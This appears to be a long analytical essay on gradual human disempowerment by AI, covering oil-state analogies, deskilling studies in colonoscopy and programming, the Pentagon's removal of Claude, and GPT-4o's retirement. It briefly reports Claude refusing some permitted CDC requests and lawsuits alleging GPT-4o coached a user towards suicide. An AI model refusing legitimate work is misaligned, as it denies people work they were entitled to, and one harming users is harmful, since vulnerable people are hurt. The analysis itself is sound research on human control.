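Oil seems to help authoritarian governments resist change. The evidence from oil gives much weaker support to Kulveit and colleagues' fear that a democracy would stop being one. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that found no average effect of oil on existing democracies. Norway remained a democracy even though its fuel exports were worth about 13% of its economy in 1995, a slightly larger share than Iran's in 1983. Laws and habits formed when the state needed its taxpayers can apparently outlast that need, at least for some decades.

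*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that these systems process, and urges governments to legislate before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Its warning relies on the claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The claim also leaves out part of the theory of oil-funded states, which is that governments often spend oil money on citizens to keep them from demanding a say. Under relative disempowerment, one would expect citizens to live comfortably but have little influence.

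In one respect AI is probably more dangerous than oil, because it might also replace a state's police, soldiers and civil servants. An oil state can do without its citizens' taxes, but it still needs some citizens to do these jobs, and they can disobey or join a revolt.

The comparison with oil states may overstate the danger in some respects. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, so a ruler can neglect his own people without losing customers. AI companies sell to the public and to businesses that serve it, so mass poverty would hurt their sales. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this could change if AI systems came to do much of the buying themselves. AI profits also go to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, when oil had no visible effect on democracy. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would become more like an oil state, while one that failed to tax them would still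 need its citizens' money but might have trouble controlling companies richer than itself.

### Shares, votes and honest advice

Owning the machines might not preserve people's power once their work has lost its value. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous, but they cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when an economy grows very fast. England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost their influence to entrepreneurs. This example is better evidence about influence than about wealth, since the aristocrats lost power gradually and to other people, and many of them stayed rich. Most people own far less than the aristocrats did. A share is also only a legal claim, so its value depends on the state continuing to enforce it.

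*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, the A-corp. It answers the worry that A-corps could end up controlling much of the economy by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can tax A-corps and give the money to workers who lose their jobs. The treatment of retired people supports this view, since governments need little from them yet spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. However, retired people have working children, and workers expect to retire, so a government that still needs workers has reasons not to cut pensions. No state has had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it doesn't need.

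Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue and leave voters with formal control while their practical control shrinks. Politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, and citizens could no longer fall back on mass protest if the police were automated. They give no example of an established democracy where this has happened, and the evidence from oil gives some reason to think that voting protects citizens' control better than they suggest.

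Others hope that AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted could warn people that they were losing influence and advise them how to keep it. But a company may understand the danger and still profit by replacing its staff. Suppose ten companies can each gain 5 units of profit by replacing their staff with AI, but each replacement costs each of the ten 1 unit because the dismissed workers buy less. Replacing its staff leaves a company 4 units better off whatever the others do, so an honest adviser would recommend it. If all ten follow this advice, each gains 5 units but loses 10, leaving it 5 units worse off than if none had.

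Every adviser in this example did its job well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can drift away from what people want while each AI system follows its instructions. The same systems might do more good by helping the ten companies negotiate a binding agreement. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tools for bargaining and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Somebody would still have to enforce the agreement, which is hardest between countries.

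### Has this happened before, and how fast could it happen?

Two centuries of automation have not made people unnecessary. As machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, people moved to other work, much of it better paid. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these machines replaced people only in narrow tasks. A calculator does the sum, but somebody has to know which sum to do, and AI can increasingly do both. Past automation is therefore a good guide to the future only if people remain better than AI at enough tasks that others will pay for.

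Wages would be a poor warning of the change. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. Wages can rise at first because cheap machine labour makes the work that still needs people more valuable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use AI assistants, similarly predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI, and only later against AI working alone. During the first stage, workers in the successful teams might feel more powerful than ever.

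Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that stage could last for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a technology is much faster than changing organisations, laws and habits to make use of it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI, which would keep people necessary.

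Slow adoption would give institutions time, but wouldn't by itself change the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their argument doesn't depend on AI spreading quickly, only on those who replace people continuing to beat those who don't. The prediction about supervision matters more, because if it is right, people will always be needed. But it could be right even if the supervision is only nominal. The boss who signs everything is a supervisor, and a company under pressure from competitors might keep her on for legal reasons while caring very little whether she does the job well.

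In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that all such scenarios leave out politics. They include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects some people to organise against AI and others to organise to defend it, possibly before it is advanced enough to replace many people. Countries would adopt it at different speeds, and some might reverse course.

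This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, but mostly to explain why these tactics would stop working. They would also say that a country that restricts AI may fall behind those that don't. Still, if their premise is right, opposition should be most effective early, when an employer still loses money in a strike and a government still needs the strikers' taxes.

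## Doctors and programmers when the AI is taken away

Employers and governments may come to need people less, but people may also come to need AI more, for instance by losing the skills to work without it. Researchers can look for such losses with a withdrawal test, which measures how well people work once the AI is taken away. The best-known result was a by-product of a trial at four Polish clinics that was studying something else.

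### Colonoscopies in Poland, Norway and Japan

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021 the Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Because of the trial, the system was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations on the days without AI with examinations from the three months before the system arrived.

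In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study and suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

The study can't show whether AI caused the fall. All four clinics introduced the system within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, Poland's national colonoscopy screening programme stopped on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference, but the researchers could adjust only for what was recorded, and more than a third of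 the records lacked a reason for the examination. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The rate dropped most at the clinic where it had been highest, 39.7%, as one would expect if that clinic had just had an unusually good three months.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing suspicious spots marked may look less carefully when the marks are missing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such a system. Doctors could start looking carefully again soon after the AI was taken away, whereas they would need practice to regain a lost skill.

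A Norwegian trial comes closer to separating the two. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, because counting polyps doesn't require a laboratory. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

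| Share of examinations with a find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (AI still in use on other days) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (AI removed) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (AI removed) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill.

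The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks, though. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Allowing for chance, their detection rate could have fallen by about five percentage points or risen by about two. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. That group also had well over a year to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill.

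In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. This resembles the Polish arrangement more closely, because the AI stayed in use in the other rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. On present evidence, doctors who still use AI on some days may do worse on the days without it, but there is little sign that the harm lasts.

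### Programmers who would rather not

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to do some of their work with AI and some without. Fortune reported that the programmers expected AI to speed them up. Instead, tasks took them 19% longer with it, so at that point they could clearly manage without AI.

METR began a larger experiment that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. By February 2026, METR (2026) had concluded that the results were unreliable and it needed a different design, mainly because more programmers were refusing to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were leaving some tasks off their lists because they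 didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

Holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most makes AI look less useful than it is. If ten tasks each take 10 hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each, it saves 26% of the time overall. If the programmer keeps those two tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 10%. In METR's raw figures, returning programmers worked 18% faster with AI and new ones 4% faster, though both figures are consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

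These refusals are evidence that programmers prefer working with AI, not that they can no longer work without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours but would take the participant 20. That participant still expected to be able to do the tasks, but didn't want to spend the extra 18 hours. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is slower but generally still possible. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

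To measure ability, METR would have to pay programmers enough to work without AI, then compare the results with their own unaided work from before they used AI. If they worked as well and as fast as before when paid $500 an hour, they would still have the skill. METR's experiment compares the same people with and without AI over the same months, so it can't show whether their unaided work is getting worse. In one alternative METR is considering, each programmer uses AI for everything or for nothing. That design could be extended to test whether unaided work gets worse by taking AI away from everyone at the end. METR expects recruiting for such an experiment to be even harder.

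Workers' preferences still matter for practical control. A company whose programmers would resign rather than write code by hand can't easily switch off its AI, even if they all remember how to code without it.

People who are still learning may be more at risk than experienced programmers. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which students had unrestricted use of OpenAI's GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions. They then scored 17% lower on exams without AI than students who had not had access to GPT-4. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did not fall behind. The trial doesn't show that programmers would respond the same way, but it suggests that how people use AI matters as well as how much.

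### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Two other copies checked each change for faults. Sumner, the only engineer supervising them, read a lot of the code, but when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

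At Anthropic's prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says his team would never have done it. Nobody could have matched the rewrite without AI, but people might still be able to maintain the result.

Sumner thinks they could. The new code follows the old so closely that, in his view, anyone who understands the Zig version also understands the Rust one. Bun also has a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in, so a person who repairs something by hand can test whether the repair worked.

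In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that a rewrite like this requires an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Both advantages come from work that people did earlier. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself over a year, before large language models were available to help.

Knowing the old code also has its limits, because a maintainer who relied on memories of Zig could easily miss code that looks the same in Rust but behaves differently. Such code caused most of the rewrite's 19 known faults, which have since been repaired. In one case, Zig always ran an instruction inside a check, but Rust left both out of the finished product, which broke a feature for web developers.

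Those memories will also become less useful, because the team plans to gradually rework the code into more typical Rust. An automatic tester already sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which writes fixes for people to review. In a few years, some of Bun's maintainers may never have known the Zig version or fixed much of the Rust version by hand.

A fairly easy test would be to take AI away from the team for a week, give them faults to repair, and compare their repair times with those for similar faults in the old code. Sumner doesn't report such a test. Gergely mentions that US export controls made Fable, the Claude model behind the rewrite, unavailable for a while, but that meant losing only one model.

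### How a skill might collapse

Park and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how people could lose a skill altogether. H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people hand to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning. It slows as people delegate more, because they get less practice, and as they near full skill, because they have less left to learn. It is also slow for people with hardly any skill to build on. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. The second part is forgetting, which grows with delegation. If the learning rate α equals the forgetting rate β, someone who delegates a fifth of their tasks settles at a skill of about 0.75, someone who delegates two fifths at about 0.35, and someone who delegates half at about 0.1.

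In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, K, exceeds their own skill, and more still when others around them are delegating. Delegation can reinforce itself, because people who delegate get less practice, fall further behind the AI and so delegate even more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people in this situation. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply. They call this decline the "enrichment paradox", after a finding in ecology that giving prey more food can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey. They estimate K by dividing an AI's test scores by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023.

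Regular practice without AI helps in the model, but less than readers might expect from the headline figure. With K at 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises final skill from 0.16 to 0.31. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full skill. In their introduction, they claim that the same policy would preserve "the majority of human capability", which their results contradict. To keep just over half of full skill, people have to do two fifths of all tasks without AI.

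Any benefit from practice is an assumption built into the first equation. The threshold also comes from the model, not from observation. In the equations alone, people who start with full skill and delegate nothing stay that way until K reaches 1. The collapse at lower values of K appears only in the simulation, where people start with less than full skill and random fluctuations can push them into the vicious circle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a hypothesis and say that current evidence supports only their rates of forgetting.

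Even those rates are poorly supported. Park and colleagues calculated each from a single figure, so the model was bound to fit. They attributed the whole Polish fall in detection to forgetting, although it may have had other causes. The students' 17% deficit was measured against other students, so it probably shows that they learned less, not that they forgot more. The model also fits two decades of school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. But that fit uses only the first equation, which doesn't contain K, so it can't test the threshold.

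The claim that the loss is practically irreversible is even weaker. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. In an appendix, they say it takes about 2,000 time units to go from no skill to half of full skill, but solving their equation with the same numbers gives about 92.

### Wanting the AI and not missing the skill

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, also expect a threshold, and suggest how to look for one. Researchers would follow people who use AI and similar people who don't, and regularly test both groups without AI. They would have to examine each person's results separately, because the group average can decline smoothly even if people's skills collapse suddenly at different times.

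Their theory also includes a test for a more complete surrender of autonomy, which they call preference inversion. It applies only if three conditions hold at once:

- the person prefers to go on delegating the task;
- the person can no longer do it unaided to the required standard;
- the person denies the loss or makes light of it.

Someone who meets only the first condition may just be delegating sensibly. METR's programmers fit that description so far, because they clearly prefer AI but nobody has shown that they can't work without it. The Polish doctors' unaided results got worse, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't ask whether they wanted to keep the AI or had noticed any change.

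The third condition is the hardest to measure. One could ask people to predict how well they would do without AI, then test them. A gap between predicted and actual performance would at least show who is mistaken about what they can do.

The second condition depends on what standard is required. Every programmer fails if they have to be as fast as Claude, but many would pass if they only have to make a safe repair within a week. The words "no longer" also exclude people who never learned the skill, so a generation that grew up with AI could depend on it completely without meeting the definition.

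### When losing a skill does no harm

Most people are worse at long division than their grandparents were, and it rarely matters. The worry that tools weaken our skills is at least as old as Plato, who has Socrates warn that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues argue that AI is different because it can take over judgement, while a calculator takes over only arithmetic. Many AI companies also profit when people use their products for longer, and some AI systems adapt to their users. Park and colleagues similarly stress how much a tool covers. Their model assumes that calculators replace 1% of mental tasks and AI replaces 80%.

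These differences are reasons to worry more about AI in general, but they don't settle whether losing a particular skill does harm. One condition for the loss to be harmless is that a person with the tool does at least as well as a skilled person without it. People with calculators easily meet this condition. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although the difference could be due to chance. Across 20 randomised trials, AI increased detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials overstate the benefit, because doctors who use AI on other days may do worse than usual when it is off.

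The user also needs a way to notice mistakes without the lost skill. Someone who has forgotten long division can still see that 400 divided by 8 isn't 5,000. But when a doctor and the AI both miss an adenoma, nobody knows at the time, and the patient may find out years later. Bun's tests provide such a check for software, as long as somebody still understands what they test.

How long people can wait if the tool fails also matters. Margondai and colleagues accept that relearning a skill is much faster than learning it the first time. Fast relearning is good enough for an accountant whose software is down for a day, but not for a pilot whose autopilot fails during a landing. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand for this reason.

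Finally, losing a skill is harmless only if nobody can take advantage of the loss. The supplier of an AI service, unlike a calculator or the carpenter's saw, can make demands. A customer who can no longer do the work has to accept them or find another supplier.

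## Governments trying to remove an AI supplier

In February 2026, the US government, about as powerful a customer as an AI company can have, decided to change suppliers. The Department of Defense had fallen out with Anthropic over what the military could do with Claude. It ordered Claude's removal and by October was using other companies' models. The dispute is fairly good evidence of what it takes for a large organisation to leave one AI supplier, but much weaker evidence of whether the military could still work without AI.

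### The two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms. Military users could analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but could not use it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law predated what AI could do.

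The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a company having a veto over the military. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to exclude the company as a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implies that the military can do without Anthropic, and the second that it can't. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

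Anthropic's veto over two uses of Claude was weaker than the dispute about it suggests. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had almost no practical control over either use. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, and once the military had a copy, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down.

Anthropic did have influence over the next version, because it trains each new model itself. A supplier's training can hinder a customer even if nobody intends it to. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

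The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, feared deliberate interference by Anthropic. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports connected the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to that use, and the court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

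### Seven months to switch

On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. In the same post he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help during that period. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

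Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude and told staff to find out what depended on it.

The military was slower to stop using Claude because it was built into other companies' products. The most important of these was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for sorting classified data and helping to choose and rank targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Maven was still using Claude in the American campaign in Iran after the ban. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud,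 Official Says* (2026).

Replacements were easy to find. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI for classified military systems. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The rest had moved by 5 October, when the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Citing that report, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the missed deadline to the number of systems that contained Claude. The whole change took a little over seven months.

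It is harder to say whether the new models are as good. Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, far faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations, though Belfiore (2026) points out in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor. Both men had good reason to say the change had gone well.

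One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the department's own platform, GenAI.mil, which didn't let users build AI agents or connect their email, so the gap doesn't measure the loss of Claude.

It is also unclear how much the Pentagon gained on the restrictions it was disputing. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that it later had to amend its agreement. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms and then, under pressure, hastily added the limits on surveillance that Anthropic had wanted. If so, the Pentagon changed suppliers and still ended up with one of the two restrictions it had rejected.

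### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first exclusion in March and struck it down on 27 August, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also said the department was free to choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

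The other exclusion relied on a 2018 law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear the challenge to it. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interfering with how the military gets "vital AI technology" in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

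Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military can't go on using systems "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny explains that the majority thought this was enough under the 2018 law, however good Anthropic's intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

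On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would. At the start of December, the petition was pending and Anthropic was shut out of military systems, but Lin's ruling left it free to sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for work unrelated to the military.

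### What each side stood to lose

| Loss | Reported figure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon loses Anthropic | Just over seven months to switch | Money spent, and any change in the quality of work |
| The Pentagon loses all advanced AI | None | Everything |
| Anthropic loses its main Pentagon contract | Up to $200 million over two years | How much the Pentagon would really have spent |
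| Anthropic also loses other agencies and defence contractors | "Multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue, by its own estimate | The actual loss |

The figures show where the government's power over Anthropic came from, but the two sides' losses can't be directly compared because the Pentagon's is in months and Anthropic's is in dollars.

The contract alone gave the Pentagon very little leverage over Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year, or $50 million in half a year. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, and it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would therefore have reduced that cash flow by at most about 1.3%, before counting what Anthropic would save by not doing the work.

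Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat. Even if "multiple billions" means only two billion, the loss would be 20 times the most the contract could bring in each year. The order was an attempt to make many of Anthropic's customers leave at once. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. When Lin blocked the order, she removed much of the government's leverage, although the exclusion from military systems stayed in place.

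Anthropic's estimate calls for some caution, because the company was trying to convince a judge that it faced serious harm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the exclusion had already cost it billions in lost business, whereas the US District Court for the Northern District of California records a forecast of what would happen if all the measures stood. Still, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

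The seven months reveal little about how badly a sudden loss of Claude would have hurt the Pentagon. The military kept using Claude in Iran while it prepared the alternatives, so it never had to work without Claude before a replacement was ready. Anthropic had also offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Leaving a hostile or newly bankrupt supplier could have been much harder.

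The lasting loss may be small, or even negative if Michael is right about ChatGPT. But a rival that can replace last year's Claude may not be able to replace the newest one, and the government's interest in Mythos, a new model that Anthropic announced in April, suggests that doing without the company wasn't quite so easy. Only weeks after the ban, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. The court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

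Michael admitted that, apart from the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". It now has several suppliers, which should make it easier to leave one next time. This also limits the damage if one of them trains a new version that behaves badly. Switching between them doesn't remove that risk, however, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings it couldn't inspect.

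### Copies that nobody can withdraw

The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the dispute partly because Anthropic could not access the Pentagon's copy. Companies that download a model have even more independence. They hold its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

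Some American companies do this with Chinese models. In a November 2026 report, the chairs of two US House committees warned that removing those models would take years.

Copies of a downloaded model would keep running if its developer went out of business. The developer also cannot raise the price of a copy or retire it, as it could if it ran the model itself. It has therefore lost most of its power over the user, but the user may need the model as much as before. If a company has built its customer service around a model, adapted the model to its own records and let its telephone staff go, losing the model would do the same damage whether the company had downloaded it or rented it.

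The downloaded model is rather like the carpenter's saw, except that it goes out of date much faster. The company can retrain its copy to some extent, but for a big improvement it has to wait until the original developer or a competitor releases a better model. The copy also keeps any hidden fault it had when downloaded.

Seven months at the Pentagon is weak evidence against the chairs' warning, because the Pentagon is one organisation whose managers could order everyone to remove Claude and check that they had. To get rid of a downloaded model, a government would have to find it in the products of many separate companies, some of which may have modified it. These companies don't need accounts with the developer, so the government couldn't ask the developer to close them. This independence protects the companies from a Chinese supplier, but it also makes it harder for their own government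 to remove the model.

### Nobody tried working without AI

The Pentagon never tried to give up AI during the dispute. Maven moved from Claude to other models, and Michael concluded that the Pentagon should have more of them. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule is partly meant to make them learn a new skill, but it could also leave them with less practice at working without AI.

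Suppose a team of analysts writes 100 reports a week with Claude, 95 with a competitor's model and 40 with no AI. Switching to the competitor would mean 5 fewer reports a week, while giving up AI would mean 60 fewer. They switch, and over the next few years they get so out of practice that they could write only 15 reports a week unaided. Giving up AI would now lose them 80 of their 95 reports. If they tested their dependence only by switching back to Claude, they would find changing suppliers as easy as before and would not notice that they had come to depend more on AI.

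To measure the larger loss, the military would have to make some teams work without any AI for long enough to reorganise, then compare their results with those of similar teams before 2024. It could do this in an exercise, without risking a real operation. The comparison would also show whether the teams were only slower or could no longer do some of the work.

A successful switch shows that a customer could refuse one supplier while others were willing to replace it. Many customers lack that practical control, and those that have it could lose it if OpenAI, Google and xAI all insisted on the same restriction. The government might then try to compel them, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic. But even if it could compel every AI company in the country, the analysts would still have no safe replacement if someone found a dangerous fault in all the companies' models. They would have to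 choose between using a faulty model and losing 80 of their 95 reports.

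## Users who opposed the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o while customers wanted to keep it, the reverse of the Pentagon case, in which the customer wanted to drop a model its supplier was happy to keep selling. GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, brought it back within days because customers protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI made the decision each time, so it had selection control throughout. But users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed the retirement by about six months, and they were attached to it partly because OpenAI had trained it on what they liked.

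### Removed, restored and removed again

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. According to the release notes quoted in Willison (2025), *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, old GPT-4o conversations would reopen in GPT-5. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but ordinary customers had no time to prepare. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers and that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

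Altman seemed a bit surprised by the protest, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for, and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, though business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other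 ChatGPT models*.

Low usage was only one of the reasons OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Company officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. At about the same time, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. One recent lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o coached a man towards suicide, while Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, says the model talked him out of killing himself.

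Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". The users were therefore separate principals with different wishes, and OpenAI could not have satisfied all of them by doing as they asked.

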